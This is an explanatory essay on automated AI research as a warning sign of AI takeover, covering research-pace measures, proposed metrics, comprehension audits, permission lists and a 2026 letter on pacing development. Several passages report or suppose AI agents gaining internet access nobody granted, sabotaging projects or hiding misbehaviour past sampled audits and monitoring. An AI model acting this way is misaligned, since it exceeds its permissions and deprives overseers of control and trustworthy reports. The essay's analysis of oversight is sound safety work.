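Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least a hundredth the size of the best training run, measured in effective compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, an experiment of a given size takes a tenth of the computing power it used to. But the best training run also becomes ten times as large, so the smallest informative experiment does too, and the developer can run no more informative experiments than before. If experiments of the old size were still informative, it could run ten times as many.

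Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models. But small experiments can badly underestimate a method whose advantage grows with scale, as they would have with the Transformer.

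AI companies could help settle this by running experiments on themselves. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If those with small budgets made nearly as much progress as those with large ones, labour would be a good substitute for chips.

Davidson has since taken what he calls an intermediate view. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he expects a significant further acceleration just as AI systems overtake the best humans in science and engineering, but acknowledges that his result depends heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement. The evidence is much stronger for a temporary speedup than for one that keeps compounding, and a temporary speedup is enough to justify watching the pace of research.

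### Research ability as a proxy

A research threshold could also be an indirect warning of takeover, if systems that are good at research tend to be good at everything else. Erdil and Barnett argue that to fully automate a researcher's job, a system must complete long projects, keep track of a great deal of context and coordinate with people, as well as reason. They infer that a system with all these abilities could do most other jobs too.

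But they also expect companies to automate much ordinary work first. In that case, a system that passed the replacement test would be very capable, but the warning would come after millions of copies had spread through the economy.

Their evidence comes mostly from other sciences. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that six need only abstract reasoning. Several of the others involve tissue samples, toxic materials or laboratory equipment. AI research is mostly digital, so Chan, Winter and colleagues expect it to be automated before most other work. Consistent with this, Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general request, with a person still supervising.

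However, if AI research is automated first because it is digital and easy to score, success at it is weaker evidence of general ability. A threshold that AI can meet with narrow skills may give early warning, but it will provide little evidence of skill at deception or strategy. Requiring broader skills will make the threshold better evidence of those abilities, but the warning will come later.

OpenAI's ratings show how badly the proxy can fail, since GPT-6 Astra was Critical for hacking while still below High for self-improvement.

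The proxy may work better for some parts of research than others. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A system that can choose a promising direction long before the results are in has some of the judgement it would need to plan a takeover, which a system that only writes good training code may lack.

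#### Where the first copies would work

The other argument for watching research is that developers would probably use their first human-level systems for it. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this. In 12 interviews, researchers said companies would keep such models to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage, and in 10 they gave limited computing power as a reason. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But in 10 interviews, researchers said that companies would have to sell access because they need revenue.

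Erdil and Barnett favour revenue as the main warning sign. They estimate that formal research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that companies spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They therefore argue that most AI systems will do ordinary work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. A company that sold 99% of this capacity would still have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading developers employ.

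A developer would therefore see its research change early, even if most of the copies worked elsewhere. But the change might not show up in the pace of progress. A developer with 200,000 automated researchers could still fail to double its pace if a shortage of experiments held it back, and then only the replacement test would detect the change.

### What a measure of pace can miss

A takeover depends on what AI systems can do and what they have access to, and the pace of progress doesn't measure either. Suppose two developers run the same model and improve at the same rate, so their acceleration factors are identical. One requires a person to approve any change its agents make to important code, and the other lets its agents make those changes without approval. The second developer is in much more danger.

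Measurements of the pace of progress also lag, because they are based on finished models. The share of work that Claude leads rose 26-fold in five months, but most of the research behind the models available in August would have happened before that rise.

A company can also meet a research threshold when there is little immediate danger. Anthropic decided in November that it had met its threshold, although METR had judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models to be low. The warning still had some basis, because the threshold concerns what faster progress may bring next. But if companies repeatedly announce that they have crossed a danger threshold and no harm follows, staff and regulators may stop taking them seriously.

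One remedy is to match the response to what the alarm means. Suppose a developer tests for dangerous biological ability every six months and introduces safeguards when a model is within six months of the dangerous level. At the normal pace, a model that narrowly misses the cutoff for safeguards at one test reaches the dangerous level at the next. If the pace doubles, it gets there after three months, halfway between tests. The developer should then test every three months or introduce safeguards twice as far ahead. Either change is a small burden if the acceleration turns out to be temporary. Halting development because of the pace alone would be a far greater burden, and would be easier to justify with evidence of a dangerous ability as well.

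### Metrics, audits and risk lines

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, because no single number can show the pace of research, the ability of the systems and their access all at once. Many track how far AI research has been automated, but several would also help detect an AI takeover that did not involve self-improvement.

| Metric | What the company would record | What it would help to reveal |
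|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to training, experiments and AI labour | Roughly how many copies work inside the company |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take without human approval | Access |
| Oversight red-teaming | How many staged sabotage attempts the monitoring catches | Whether stealth would succeed |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Misalignment in everyday use |
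| Capital share of research spending | Computing costs as a share of the total | How far AI has replaced staff |

Companies could start tracking some of these metrics almost immediately, since they already know what they spend on chips and staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for several metrics, including the distribution of computing power and subversion incidents. They recommend that companies track permission lists, the metric most directly concerned with access, but do not include them among the best candidates for reporting to governments.

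Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that nobody has said what value of any of these metrics should make a company stop. They also call the metrics lagging, whereas Chan, Padarath and colleagues call test scores a leading indicator. These descriptions are compatible because a model's score on research tasks comes before people put the model to work, but after the research that produced the model.

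#### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. Without help from AI, those people would have to show, between them, a deep understanding of its design and of what the code does, and familiarity with the main findings. If they failed, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depends on it, until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases.

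There are signs that people at AI companies are losing track of the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the code had grown while human reviewers commented less per line.

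Because auditors would examine only a sample, the scheme would be better at finding widespread ignorance than a single hidden problem. If nobody understands 10% of a company's projects, an auditor who picks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the figure is 1%, the chance falls to 18%. A model that sabotaged one project would probably go unnoticed unless the auditors concentrated on the most sensitive work.

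The audits would help most against a loss of control inside a research company, whether or not progress was accelerating. They would help less with a model that turned out to be superhuman. The audits do not require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do that well. A team could understand every step of its training method and pass the audit without knowing that its model was superhuman.

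#### Lines around self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, wants to define when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. When it announced the project, it noted that there were no agreed signals for this. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify risk thresholds that developers and governments can act on, and to plan how they should respond when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, considers how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

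Looking at configurations is promising because the same model can be much more dangerous if it can start training runs or change its own monitoring. But a threshold that separates routine development from self-improvement would class all three non-recursive routes as routine, so other thresholds would be needed too.

#### Counting copies and access

It would be more direct to limit how many AI copies a developer runs and what they may do. Neither measure is enough to judge the risk alone, since ten million copies that answer customers' questions may pose less risk than a thousand that can change security software without approval. Each week, a developer could use its computing records and permission lists to count the copies that have sensitive access and no human check. It would not need to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

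Permission lists record only what a system is allowed to do. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents obtained internet access that nobody had given them. A count based on permissions would have missed this, so a developer would also need to log what its agents do and test whether they can get around their restrictions. The count also would not cover stolen models or a small team that reports to nobody.

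Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they use AI systems internally, how they decide to expand that use, and what goes wrong. They also suggest that outside evaluators might test systems before companies use them internally. These measures would help with every route to AI takeover. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues think the strictest requirements are probably most justified for companies with the greatest research abilities, so a company whose AI system was dangerously good at hacking but poor at research might face weaker ones.

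### Red lines and the call to pace development

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Timing is also difficult, because a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing. One former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the researchers supported some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies had automated their research.

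The survey is better evidence of which arguments researchers find convincing than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Staff at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The number of worried researchers also depends on the question. Field and colleagues report 20 worried researchers out of 25, but Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same survey, count only 14 who rated automated research as a serious or primary risk. All the interviews took place before the acceleration METR measured was apparent.

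Within a year, many people inside the companies, including Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter asking for a way to slow down. The letter was launched on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated research might accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

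OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and MINT Research reports that it soon had more than 1,300 signatures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his company helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls that wording careful and slightly vague, which may have made it easier for competitors to sign.

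Brendan McCord, a critic of the letter, argued that this vagueness hid the main disagreement. For example, OpenAI did not want a federal evaluator to be able to block releases, while Anthropic had proposed giving the government that power. McCord also objected that "pacing" gives regulators nothing stable to regulate, because progress can move between chips, algorithms, data and training methods. He said officials would have to rely on their own discretion and on secret evidence. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, replied that governments already use broad emergency powers in finance and medicine. He understood the signatories to want controls only on training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power.

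McCord's objection is serious for any policy based on the pace of research, because outsiders could not check most of the evidence in Anthropic's case. A limit on computing power is easier to verify. It would also cover a very large model built without help from AI, although the letter is about automated development. But it would miss a powerful algorithm that needed few chips, and it would not limit the number of copies of a model a company had already trained.

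How urgent the letter seems depends on the dispute about compounding. Samuel Hammond, a co-author of Chan, Winter and colleagues' paper, defended the letter by predicting that automated research would produce, at least once a day, advances that now take three to six months. That would be at least 90 times the current pace. If software alone produced that speedup on a fixed stock of chips, the equal-weight formula would require an elasticity of about 0.87 or more. Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.7 would rule out a speedup that large, but would still allow one large enough to outpace most governments' plans.

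According to MINT Research, a draft US Senate bill would instead have required companies to alert the Commerce Department promptly to any significant jump in capability. It would also have let the government ask a court to block models that broke the rules. The bill stalled in late July, two days after the letter appeared, partly because Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department's continuing power to seek such orders. A duty to report jumps would apply whether they came from automated research, a new algorithm or a larger model, but companies would first have to notice them.
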